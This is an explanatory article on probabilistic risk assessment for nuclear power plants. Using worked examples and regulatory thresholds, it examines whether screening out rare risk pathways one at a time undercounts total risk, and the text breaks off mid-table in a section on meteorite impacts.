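# Does screening out low-frequency risk pathways one at a time undercount total risk?

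## What is a risk pathway, and how do pathways make a total?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will cause a particular harm. Analysts list the chains of events that could lead to the harm, estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be, and combine the results. Nuclear engineers developed the method for power reactors, where serious accidents are so rare that their frequency is hard to estimate well by counting past ones. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the framework to a 1967 proposal by Farmer and its first comprehensive use to the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

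A pathway, or scenario, is a chain of events that leads from a starting event to a defined harm. A real plant has far more pathways than anyone can study in detail, so analysts drop those below some cut-off, which they call screening. Whether the dropped pathways could together pose a serious risk depends on how pathways combine into a total. The arithmetic is the same for any assessment that takes threats one at a time, including one of an AI system.

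### Risk as a list of scenarios

The NRC's definition of risk comes from two risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each possible scenario then fills one row of a table, with a description s, a likelihood p and a consequence x. The risk is the whole table:

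R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Many engineers define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of one death both equal 0.1 expected deaths, but few people would plan for them the same way. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities starting from the worst. At each level of damage, the running sum is the chance of damage at least that great, and the resulting curve keeps information that is lost in a single average.

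Each row in the table is a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes in many places, each with slightly different results, and the analyst chooses how finely to divide them. Kaplan and Garrick ask that the categories not overlap, so that no event appears in two rows.

Much reactor risk analysis considers a single type of harm, chosen in advance. This is usually core damage, in which the reactor core loses its covering of water and heats up until severe fuel damage is likely, on a scale that could affect public health if the radioactive material escaped. Since every pathway then ends in the same harm, their frequencies can simply be added. The total is the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 US reactor units, which ranged from about 4 ×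 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The median was about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one accident in 20,000 reactor-years.

### Frequency and probability

A frequency is the average number of events per unit of time. It can exceed one, as when a machine breaks down three times a year. A probability is a number without units between zero and one, and it must refer to a stated occasion or period, such as the next time someone starts the machine.

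For events that occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one in a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is below about 0.1, this is very nearly λt, so people who work with rare events can use "probability" and "frequency" interchangeably without much harm. Over longer periods, the two differ more. Siu and colleagues use the example of a plant that loses its outside electricity supply 0.05 times a year. The chance of a loss in any one year is 4.9 percent, close to the frequency. Over 20 years, the average interval between such losses, λt equals 1, but the chance of at least one loss is only 63 percent. A plant that has gone 19 years without a loss faces the same risk next year as it did in the first.

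Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability differently, which can confuse a reader who moves between the two texts. For them, a frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and a probability is a degree of belief. For example, an analyst who does not know a plant's exact core damage frequency holds a probability distribution over its possible values.

Reactor analysts assign a frequency to the starting event and a probability to each failure that follows. They multiply these together to get the frequency of the whole pathway.

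### From trees to cut sets

An invented and much simplified reactor shows how risk pathways work. It loses outside power an average of 0.05 times a year. When that happens, the nuclear reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so water must keep flowing over it. Either of two backup diesel generators can power the plant's electric pumps, and both feed through the same switchboard. Another pump runs on the plant's own steam instead of electricity, but an operator has to open a valve to use it.

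An event tree starts with the loss of outside power and splits according to whether each safety function works or fails. The first split is whether emergency power comes on. If it does, the next is whether the electric pumps run. If either emergency power or the electric pumps fail, the last split is whether the steam-driven pump delivers water. Two branches end in core damage. On one, emergency power and the steam-driven pump both fail. On the other, emergency power comes on, but the electric pumps and the steam-driven pump both fail.

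A fault tree works backward from the failure of one function to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. Emergency power fails if (generator A fails AND generator B fails) OR the switchboard fails. The steam-driven pump delivers nothing if it breaks down OR the operator does not open the valve.

Joining the trees produces cut sets, which are sets of component failures and human errors that together are enough to cause the harm. Analysts normally work with minimal cut sets, in which every failure or error is needed to cause the harm. Suppose the probability of failure when needed is 0.02 for each generator, 0.0001 for the switchboard, 0.0002 for the electric pumps as a group and 0.03 for the steam-driven pump, and the probability that the operator misses the valve is 0.01. There are six minimal cut sets, each beginning with the loss of outside power.

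| Failures after the loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators, steam-driven pump | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.03 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Electric pumps, steam-driven pump | 0.05 × 0.0002 × 0.03 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Both generators, valve error | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Switchboard, steam-driven pump | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.03 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Electric pumps, valve error | 0.05 × 0.0002 × 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
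| Switchboard, valve error | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.01 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Total** | | **1.4 × 10⁻⁶** |

The total is the part of the core damage frequency that comes from losses of outside power. A full assessment would do the same for pipe breaks, fires, floods, earthquakes and other starting events, and add the results. Dividing the total by the frequency of the starting event, 0.05, gives the conditional core damage probability, 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is the chance of core damage given that outside power has been lost. The NRC calculates this probability after real incidents to help decide how large an inspection team to send.

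### What multiplying assumes

Analysts calculate everything in the table by multiplying the probabilities of failures that must all occur and adding the frequencies of alternative pathways.

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if one generator's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The general rule is to multiply the probability of the first failure by the probability of the second *given the first*. *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations*, a 2021 technical report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses this rule in its formula for a scenario, where each probability is conditional, where appropriate, on the events before it.

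Suppose both generators draw on the same fuel tank, and that if one fails, the other also fails one time in five. The chance of losing both is then 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, ten times the earlier figure. The frequencies of the two cut sets that contain both generators also rise tenfold, and the plant's total rises from 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, although each generator is as reliable as before. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and checking the components one by one will not reveal it.

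### What adding assumes

Adding is exact when the alternatives exclude each other. Branches of an event tree do, since emergency power cannot both come on and fail to come on. Cut sets need not. The steam-driven pump may break down on the same night that the operator forgets the valve, and a sum of 0.03 and 0.01 counts that night twice. The correct formula subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

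If the two pump failures are independent, their overlap is 0.0003. Removing every overlap in the example lowers the total from 1.40 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.39 × 10⁻⁶, a correction of less than 1 percent. The correction is no longer small when events are common. If two independent failures each have a probability of 0.5, their probabilities sum to 1, but the chance of at least one failure is 0.75.

If the individual figures are right, their sum can overstate the chance that at least one pathway on the list occurs but can never understate it, whether or not the pathways depend on one another. An undercount must therefore come from a figure that is too low, as with the generators, or from a pathway that is missing from the list.

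Adding rates over time requires further assumptions. Siu and colleagues derive the rule by treating the pathways as competing processes, where the first to finish causes core damage. If the pathways are independent and each has a constant rate, the rate of core damage is the sum of their rates. The derivation also assumes that the plant doesn't change, that events in one period don't affect those in another, and that separate events almost never coincide. Real plants meet these three conditions only approximately. Equipment gets replaced, and a component that is out of service for months can contribute to more than one accident sequence during that time, though the IAEA expects such effects to be small in most practical work.

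The same rule works across reactors. Siu and colleagues add up the estimates for the whole US fleet and get roughly 5 × 10⁻³ core damage accidents a year, or about a 5 percent chance of at least one in ten years if nothing changes. So a frequency that looks negligible at one plant is much less negligible for a country with about a hundred of them. If one disaster can damage several reactors, as the 2011 tsunami did at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan, the sum still gives the expected number of damaged reactors, because averages add whether or not events are linked, but it no longer gives the chance of at least one accident, because the damage comes in clusters.

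### Why the list is always incomplete

A system of 100 parts, each of which either works or fails, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, even ignoring the order and timing of failures. Event trees and fault trees make the number manageable by grouping states that lead to the same result. Siu and colleagues say a typical reactor model still has thousands or even millions of accident sequences.

A scenario may be absent from a model because the analysts judged it unimportant for the decision at hand, or because nobody knew about it when the model was built. Some whole classes of event usually fall outside the scope. For example, the published ranges for core damage frequency typically leave out sabotage, other security matters and the ageing of the plant. A scenario's absence does not mean that anyone believes it is impossible.

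Critics of the Reactor Safety Study argued in the 1970s that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that no analysis can list every scenario, but replied that this did not count against reactors in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. They proposed adding a row called "other" to the table for every scenario not listed elsewhere, and estimating its frequency as they would for the rest of the rows. The estimate uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and the evidence is that no scenario in the category has happened yet.

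The extra row is useful because it makes the list logically complete, but the estimate in it is likely to be weak. Siu and colleagues ran a similar calculation for another event with no occurrences, a large early release of radioactive material from a US reactor. They obtained a 90 percent range of 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year from zero events in about 3,840 reactor-years, and they warn that such results depend heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand. The upper end of that range is as high as the highest *total* core damage frequency in their survey of US plants, so a clean record of that length cannot show that the unlisted scenarios are negligible.

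When analysts drop known pathways on purpose, they normally judge each one separately, which can remove a large share of the total. In the invented plant, a cut-off of 7 × 10⁻⁸ a year removes one cut set and 3.6 percent of the total, while a cut-off of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ removes four of the six and 36 percent. The result also depends on how the analyst drew up the list. If the analyst splits the valve error into ten separate errors with a probability of 0.001 each, every cut set that contains one drops below even the lower cut-off, and a quarter of the total disappears with no change to the plant.

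Safety goals apply to total risk. The IAEA standard for testing a plant against such a goal calls for an assessment that covers all starting events, hazards and operating conditions, unless the goal is narrower or the analysts can show by other means that what they left out does not threaten compliance. A cut-off on single pathways does not show this, because it limits the size of each omitted pathway but not their number or combined risk.

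## How does a risk assessment decide which pathways to leave out?

Nuclear analysts leave pathways out of a risk assessment at four stages. They first list the hazards that might affect the plant and cross most of them off. They then set aside starting events that seem too rare to matter. When they study fire, they divide the plant into compartments and drop those where a fire would do little harm. Finally, the software that combines the event trees and fault trees discards every cut set below a chosen frequency, a step called truncation.

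Most of the rules for leaving out pathways apply to one item at a time, but analysts sometimes add up what they drop. They do this for many fire compartments, and truncation comes with a test of the total.

### Crossing hazards off the list

A hazard is a broad type of threat, such as earthquakes or aircraft crashes, and one hazard can set off many pathways. *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, describes a list of 68 external hazards that many US plant owners use. The list comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry.

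Golovchuk and Van Opstal (2018), in *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium*, assessed 97 hazards for the two nuclear sites, Tihange and Doel. They could dismiss most of them without calculating a core damage frequency. Some hazards cannot occur at the site, such as permafrost or, at inland Tihange, a storm surge. Others build up slowly enough for staff to respond, or do no more damage than something the plant can already withstand. Hail, for example, is no worse for the buildings than debris thrown by a tornado. A few hazards took more thought, such as the Eifel volcanic field in Germany, which is about 125 km from Tihange and within the 300 km at which volcanic ash can be a concern. But most of the ash from its best-known eruption fell close to the volcano, and the prevailing wind does not blow toward the plant.

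Another of the Belgian criteria lets analysts drop a hazard if it is much rarer than one they have already dropped and could not have worse consequences. This is reasonable for any single hazard, but analysts could drop a hundred hazards this way without being prompted to count them.

Golovchuk and Van Opstal quantified the remaining hazards. For lightning, they started from 66 lightning-related events at US reactors over 1,226 reactor-years, 21 of which involved a loss of outside power and 18 a reactor shutdown. They scaled the frequencies down by a factor of 5.68 for Tihange and 8.4 for Doel, because lightning is less common in Belgium, and put the results into the existing plant models. The core damage frequency was about 10⁻⁷ a year or lower. For solar storms, which can disable power grids, they assumed one extreme storm every 150 years and multiplied that frequency by 0.1 for the chance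 that the storm would seriously affect the Belgian plants, a figure based on engineering judgement. The result was also about 10⁻⁷.

Their limit for dropping a hazard was about 10⁻⁷ a year. They write that their limits are "not intended to be sharp lines", so an analyst can still drop a hazard slightly above the limit if the calculation was cautious enough. They kept four families of hazards for further analysis: earthquakes, external flooding, loss of outside power and loss of the plant's main source of cooling water.

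The US rule is more explicit. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), a guide to what makes an assessment good enough for regulatory decisions, gives three grounds for dropping a hazard, any one of which is sufficient:

- The hazard meets the criteria in the NRC's standard plan for reviewing reactor safety reports.
- The design-basis hazard, which is the most severe event the plant's designers allowed for, has a mean frequency below 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the conditional core damage probability if it happens is below 0.1.
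- The core damage frequency from the hazard is below 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

Under the second and third criteria, the analysis must be "demonstrably conservative", meaning that it errs toward overstating the risk. The two criteria are consistent, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 is 10⁻⁶. For example, analysts can leave floods out if the flood a plant was built to withstand comes less than once in 100,000 years and the plant would avoid core damage in more than nine out of ten such floods.

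How much this omits depends on the plant. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV*, infer that 10⁻⁶ was meant to be a small fraction of the total, because it is 1 percent of 10⁻⁴, the highest core damage frequency at which a US plant can normally apply for changes to its licence on risk grounds. In the survey by Siu and colleagues, 10⁻⁶ is 2 percent of the total for the median US plant (5 × 10⁻⁵) and 25 percent for the plant with the lowest estimate (4 × 10⁻⁶). These percentages are for a single hazard, and the NRC's rule sets no limit on the sum of all the hazards screened out under it.

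### How thresholds differ between countries

The US figure is at the lenient end of those the Nuclear Energy Agency collected.

| Source of the threshold | A hazard may be left out if |
|---|---|
| United States, engineering societies' standard | Core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁶ a year, or the design-basis hazard is below 10⁻⁵ a year with a conditional core damage probability below 0.1 |
| United States, an older review of external hazards | Core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁷ a year |
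| ASAMPSA_E, a project on assessment methods | Fuel damage frequency is below 10⁻⁷ a year, or below 1 percent of the plant's overall figure if that is lower |
| Canada, existing reactors | Frequency of a large radioactive release is below 10⁻⁷ a year |
| Switzerland | Core or fuel damage frequency is below 10⁻⁹ a year |

The limit in the US standard is a thousand times higher than the one in the Swiss guideline. The Canadian limit is harder to compare because it covers only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material. If one core damage accident in ten released that much, the Canadian limit of 10⁻⁷ would correspond to a core damage limit of 10⁻⁶, the same as the American one.

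Several other numbers in the survey define the events a plant's designers must allow for, rather than what an analyst can leave out of a risk model. Russia uses 10⁻⁴ a year for natural hazards and 10⁻⁶ for man-made ones, and Germany uses 10⁻⁵ for earthquakes and 10⁻⁴ for floods. Germany generally doesn't use screening criteria for external hazards and instead specifies how to treat each one.

The Nuclear Energy Agency also found that many of the documents give a number without explaining why it was chosen. In one IAEA method from 2016, analysts can drop a group of linked hazards if its large early release frequency is less than 10 percent of the figure for the plant's internal events. The agency notes that the 10 percent has no stated technical basis. Few of the documents specify whether a threshold applies to a mean or a median. Without a stated reason, analysts can't easily judge whether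 a threshold suits a plant with a different level of risk or a longer list of hazards.

Canada's standard, N290.17, sets a broader requirement. Analysts must use conservative methods, justify each omission, and make sure that screening does not affect the assessment of risk, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's summary. The last condition applies to the assessment as a whole, so many small omissions could together violate it. Taken literally, it would forbid omitting any pathway that carries risk, so in practice it needs a tolerance. The numerical tolerance in the survey's summary, 10⁻⁷ a year for large releases, applies to each hazard separately.

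### Starting events and the width of a category

The NRC next has analysts identify starting events and group those the plant would respond to in the same way. It then calls for "proper screening" of individual or grouped events, but sets no limit on the combined frequency of those screened out.

Splitting an item can push every piece below the threshold, as with the invented plant's valve error, so the result depends on whether analysts group items before screening them. Suppose ten kinds of pipe break each contribute 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the threshold is 10⁻⁶. Analysts would drop all ten if they screened them one by one, but would keep them if they grouped them first, because together they contribute 3 × 10⁻⁶.

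The same problem arises when analysts divide a hazard by severity. They have good reason to, because a mild dust storm and a violent one can have very different effects, and treating them alike can hide the rare events that do the most damage. The IAEA safety guide *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) permits analysts to screen each severity class separately but warns them to make sure the division does not remove the whole hazard or seriously understate its risk.

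The guide also covers hazards that are negligible alone but dangerous together. For example, a severe storm might bring heavy rain and cause a dam to fail at the same time. The IAEA recommends that analysts list possible combinations before screening out single hazards, because a hazard they have already removed can't be included in a combination.

### Fire compartments

In fire risk assessments, analysts do add up the risk from the pathways they leave out. They divide the plant into compartments, usually rooms or other enclosed areas, and screen them in two rounds.

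The first round is qualitative. According to the IAEA, analysts can drop a compartment if it contains very little that could burn and a fire is very unlikely to spread from it. They can also drop a compartment if it contains no equipment whose loss would start an accident or hinder a safe shutdown, and a fire is very unlikely to spread from it to a compartment with such equipment. For this purpose, they assume that the fire destroys everything in the compartment and that nobody puts it out.

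In the second round, analysts estimate the frequency of fire in each remaining compartment and multiply it by the conditional core damage probability if everything there is lost. The total for fire is the sum over compartments:

fire core damage frequency = Σ fᵢ × CCDPᵢ

where fᵢ is the frequency of fire in compartment i and CCDPᵢ is the conditional core damage probability. The IAEA suggests two limits. One applies to the combined contribution of every compartment that analysts drop. The other applies to each compartment and should be at least ten times lower. The guide leaves the actual values open, and they can be fixed numbers or fractions of another part of the plant's risk.

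Suppose the combined limit is 10⁻⁶ a year and the individual limit is 10⁻⁷. If forty compartments each contribute 5 × 10⁻⁸, the individual test alone would screen out all of them. Their sum is 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the combined limit, so analysts applying both tests would have to keep at least twenty for detailed study.

The estimated risk of the dropped compartments also stays in the results. Under NRC guidance, likewise, a compartment below the numerical threshold gets no further detailed analysis, but analysts add its contribution to the plant's total fire risk. Estimates at this stage are usually conservative, so errors will tend to overstate the risk. The NRC also has analysts reconsider every compartment, including the dropped ones, when they look for fires that spread from room to room.

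The qualitative round has no such check. Under the NRC guide, compartments dropped in that round are left out of the numerical assessment, except in the search for spreading fires. EPRI and NRC's *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities*, a detailed US manual issued in draft in 2004, places the qualitative screening before analysts build the fire risk model, so they have no core damage frequency for those compartments to add to the total. The omission may well be harmless, since the rooms contain little of importance, but analysts have to estimate its size by judgement.

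The IAEA also recommends keeping rough estimates for other hazards inside the plant, such as floods from burst pipes. If a deliberately pessimistic estimate shows that a hazard needs no detailed study, analysts should still add that estimate to the others and include the sum in the final results.

### Lowering the cut-off until the total settles

In the last step, truncation, the software drops cut sets below a cut-off because the joined trees for a real plant can produce more than a computer can handle. The cut-off applies to each cut set separately, like the threshold for external hazards, but here analysts can easily rerun the calculation with a lower cut-off and see how much the total changes.

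The NRC requires this kind of stability. Analysts should set the cut-off relative to the plant's core damage frequency, and low enough that the result is "stable with respect to further reduction". The guide doesn't define "stable" numerically, so analysts need another source, or their own judgement, to decide how small the change in the result must be.

The table below shows how the test works on the invented plant from the previous section, whose total is 1.40 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The middle column gives the total left after the software drops every cut set below the cut-off. The right-hand column gives the total left if the analyst first splits the valve error into ten, as before.

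| Cut-off (per year) | Total, valve error as one event | Total, valve error split into ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.40 × 10⁻⁶ |

At the highest cut-off, the calculated risk is zero, even though the plant's true total is above the cut-off. As the cut-off falls, both versions of the model approach the true total, and how the analyst divided up the valve error stops mattering. An analyst who applies a threshold once, without rerunning the model at lower cut-offs, doesn't get this correction.

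The test can still miss risk. In the split version, an analyst who lowered the cut-off from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁸ would see no change and might stop there, with a quarter of the risk missing. Lowering it by a factor of ten would have revealed most of the missing risk. But no step size is safe for every model, because many very small cut sets could always lie just below the last cut-off tried.

The test also covers only what is in the model. If an analyst has already screened out a hazard, the model has no cut sets for it, and lowering the cut-off will not restore it. The total can therefore be stable and still omit most of what the earlier stages removed.

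### Scaling the threshold for safer plants

A fixed threshold becomes a larger share of the total as plants get safer. The AP1000, a newer reactor made by Westinghouse, shows how far this can go. Fiely and colleagues give these estimates of its core damage frequency:

| Source of risk | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Internal events, such as equipment failures | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Flood | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
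| Fire | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Earthquake (an added allowance) | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Total** | **2.2 × 10⁻⁶** |

Under the ordinary US threshold, analysts could leave out a hazard just under 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, even though it would be nearly half as large as this total and larger than any single line in the table.

The NRC guide therefore makes an exception for new designs with much lower risk, such as those with a core damage frequency from internal events below 10⁻⁶ a year. For these designs, analysts should adjust both the threshold and the one for starting events according to the plant's baseline risk. The guide gives no formula. Fiely and colleagues take the new threshold to be 10⁻⁸, which is 1 percent of 10⁻⁶. One percent of the AP1000's own figure for internal events would be lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁹.

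Scaling keeps each omission small compared with the plant's total, but the rule still applies to hazards one at a time. If each of the 68 hazards on EPRI's list were just below 10⁻⁸ a year, they would add up to about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 31 percent of the AP1000's total. Real plants should be far below this sum because many of the hazards are impossible at any given site, but the rule alone does not prevent it.

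### The dispute over the lower threshold

Fiely and colleagues, who all work for Westinghouse, argue that the scaled threshold creates a lot of work for little benefit. Analysts can easily screen out solar flares and meteorites at an old plant but must study them much more closely at a new one, even though these hazards are no more frequent there. Their frequencies are often far too low to determine from the historical record.

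They give solar flares as an example. A geomagnetic storm stronger than that of March 1989 has an estimated frequency of 0.0196 a year. If it cuts off outside power with no prospect of recovery, the conditional core damage probability is about 10⁻⁶ or less, so the contribution is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. A much larger flare, larger than any seen in 400 years of observations, might also disable the plant's control systems. They estimate its frequency at 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year and its contribution at about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. Together, the two contributions are about twice the 10⁻⁸ threshold, although they would add only about 1 percent to the AP1000's total. To bring the estimate below the threshold, analysts would probably have to study the physics of solar storms instead of counting past ones.

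Fiely and colleagues doubt that such work would improve the plant. Fire and earthquakes already make up almost three-quarters of the AP1000's core damage frequency, so a more precise figure for solar flares is unlikely to change which equipment matters most. This is a persuasive reason for engineers to spend their time elsewhere, but a weaker reason to leave solar flares out of the total, because a contribution can be worth counting even when it suggests no design change. Regulators also compare the total with safety goals, and a risk that nobody can reduce counts as much as any other in that comparison.

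Their first proposal is to base the threshold on the core damage frequency from all hazards instead of internal events alone. For the AP1000 that would give 2 × 10⁻⁸, about 1 percent of the total, and ideally this value would stay fixed when the plant's risk model changed. ASAMPSA_E had already recommended 1 percent of overall risk, and comparing a hazard with the total is more logical than comparing it with one part. But the proposal would barely help with the paper's own examples. The estimate for solar flares would almost exactly equal the new threshold, and the preliminary estimate for meteorites, 6.15 × 10⁻⁸, would still be about three times the threshold. The threshold would also depend on the earthquake allowance, the largest item in the total. If engineers had deliberately set that allowance high, the threshold would rise with it, making other hazards easier to leave out.

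The second proposal concerns events so violent that they would certainly damage the core whatever the design. Fiely and colleagues see little point in refining frequency estimates for these events, because design changes wouldn't help and the events would probably devastate the surrounding area anyway. They appeal to the NRC's health objectives, which limit the risk that reactor accidents add for people living nearby to 0.1 percent of the risk they already face from other causes.

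That reasoning works only if the event itself would kill the people a reactor accident might harm. In the paper's example of a volcanic super-eruption, destruction would be nearly complete within about 60 miles, but the effects could reach plants up to 500 miles away. Core damage is plausible at that distance, and many people might survive the eruption only to face further danger from a reactor accident. The health objectives also apply to the total risk from reactor accidents, so appealing to them requires some idea of how much the omitted events contribute together.

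The third, narrower proposal is to leave out events that would devastate a continent or the whole world, such as the impact of a meteorite more than 1.5 km across. Fiely and colleagues think current guidelines may already allow this and want the guidelines to make it explicit. This proposal is the easiest of the three to defend, because a damaged reactor would add little to such a catastrophe and because a report could state the exclusion openly. However, it would not save much work. Fiely and colleagues acknowledge that the meteorite estimate would remain above the threshold even without the largest impacts.

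Reactor risk models normally leave out wars and pandemics, which have happened every few decades or centuries. The Nuclear Energy Agency considers the argument that they could therefore also leave out events with a frequency of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ a year. But if wars can cause core damage, a model without them already understates total risk, and leaving out rare natural events lowers the estimate further.

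The practice for fire compartments suggests that analysts could also save work by keeping a rough estimate of a small hazard's risk in the total, without refining it further. For the AP1000, adding the preliminary figures for solar flares and meteorites would raise the core damage frequency from 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. However, adding enough pessimistic estimates would make the total too high and make it harder to tell which risks deserve attention.

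## When do many omitted pathways add up to a large risk?

If N pathways are screened out because each has a frequency below a threshold t, their combined frequency, the omitted remainder, is less than N × t. The remainder is the sum f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N, and each term is less than t. The bound holds whether or not the pathways are independent.

The number of pathways matters as much as the threshold. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶ a year, ten omitted pathways can add at most 10⁻⁵ a year, while a thousand could add up to 10⁻³, or one accident in a thousand years.

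### A ceiling for 68 hazards

If all 68 external hazards on EPRI's list were just below the usual US screening threshold of 10⁻⁶ a year, they would add up to nearly 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year. That is about two-thirds of the US guideline for a plant's total core damage frequency (10⁻⁴) and more than the median US plant's estimated total (5 × 10⁻⁵).

Including combinations of hazards raises the upper limit further. The 68 hazards form 2,278 possible pairs, and according to the Nuclear Energy Agency, EPRI's method assumes that the screening criteria for single hazards also apply to combinations. If every pair were just below 10⁻⁶ a year, they would add up to about 2.3 × 10⁻³ a year, about 23 times the guideline.

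Real plants should be far below both figures, mainly because analysts can exclude most hazards on physical grounds, as the Belgian analysts did. Grouping hazards also lowers the maximum. If analysts follow EPRI's advice and combine tornadoes, hurricanes, straight-line winds and wind-borne debris into a single "high wind" group, the most the four can contribute falls from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ a year.

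Even hazards that need a calculation may be well below the threshold. In the Belgian study, lightning and solar storms were each about 10⁻⁷ a year. Suppose analysts exclude 58 of the 68 hazards on physical grounds and the other ten average 10⁻⁷. Those ten then add up to about 10⁻⁶ a year, or 2 percent of the median plant's total.

Most pairs of unrelated hazards are even rarer. Two kinds of storm that each strike once a century and last a day will overlap about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. If one in a hundred of these overlaps led to core damage, the pair would add about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ per year to the core damage frequency.

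When N × t is far below the safety goal, analysts know the omissions are harmless without studying them further. A ceiling of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ is too high to support that conclusion, so analysts have to base their confidence on what they know about the individual hazards.

### When small pathways fade away

An analyst needs only a count of the pathways to calculate the ceiling, but estimating the remainder also requires knowing how quickly the number of pathways grows as their frequency falls.

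Sort the pathways into bands that each cover a tenfold range of frequency, such as 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸. Suppose each band holds k times as many pathways as the one above it. The average pathway in it is also ten times rarer, so the band contributes k/10 as much risk. If the first omitted band contributes C, the remainder is:

C × [1 + k/10 + (k/10)² + (k/10)³ + …]

If k is less than 10, the terms shrink and the sum approaches C/(1 − k/10) as analysts add bands. That limit is 1.25C for k = 2 and 5C for k = 8. If k is 10, every band contributes C, so the sum keeps growing. If k is more than 10, each band contributes more than the one above, and the rarest pathways dominate the total.

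The table below applies this to a list of six bands, with three above the threshold and three below.

| Increase in number of pathways for each tenfold drop in frequency | Share of total risk omitted |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8% |
| 5 times | 11% |
| 8 times | 34% |
| 10 times | 50% |
| 20 times | 89% |

The omitted share of total risk ranges from negligible to nearly all of it, even though the most frequent pathways in every row have frequencies up to a thousand times the threshold.

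The same result follows from a power law, in which the number of pathways with a frequency above f is A × f^(−b). The constant A sets the overall number of pathways, and b sets how fast the number grows, with k = 10^b. The number of pathways in a narrow range df around f is then A b f^(−b−1) df. Multiplying by f gives the risk they contribute, and integrating from the lowest frequency on the list, f_min, up to the threshold gives the remainder:

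R = [A b / (1 − b)] × [t^(1−b) − f_min^(1−b)]

For b below 1, the term with f_min shrinks toward zero as the list extends to rarer pathways, so it hardly matters where the list stops. For b above 1, that term dominates, and the remainder depends mostly on where the list stops. When b = 1, the formula becomes R = A ln(t/f_min), which grows slowly but without limit as f_min falls.

A system of 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible triples. If each component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of order when needed, and failures are independent, each pair has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each triple 10⁻⁹. Each triple is a thousand times rarer than each pair, but there are only about 33 times as many triples, which corresponds to a k of about 3.2. If pairs and triples are equally likely to cause harm, the triples add only about 3 percent to the risk from pairs.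 This pattern allows a calculated total to settle as analysts lower the cut-off.

In a large system, combinations of three failed components contribute more risk than pairs only when, on average, more than about three components are out of order at once. A well-maintained plant should be far below that level if failures are independent. However, backup equipment prevents many short combinations of failures from causing harm, so longer combinations make up more of the remaining risk.

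### Seventeen sizes of meteorite

Small contributions don't always fade. The study of the AP1000 by Fiely and colleagues includes a preliminary estimate of the risk from meteorites, divided into 17 ranges of size. They start from a power law for how often an object more than L kilometres across hits the Earth:

impacts per year = 1.8368 × 10⁻⁶ × L^(−2.354)

For each size range, they use an impact simulator to find how far from the impact the blast would still produce winds of 100 mph. They treat any plant within that distance as damaged, which they acknowledge is pessimistic, since newer plants can probably withstand stronger winds. They then multiply the frequency of impacts by the share of the Earth's surface within that radius. Objects 25 to 50 m across, for example, arrive 8.73 × 10⁻³ times a year and have a damage radius of 24 km, so the frequency at any one site is:

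8.73 × 10⁻³ × (π × 24²) / (5.10 × 10⁸) = 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year

The table below combines their 17 ranges into four groups.

| Diameter of object | Ranges in the group | Largest single range (per year) | Sum (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
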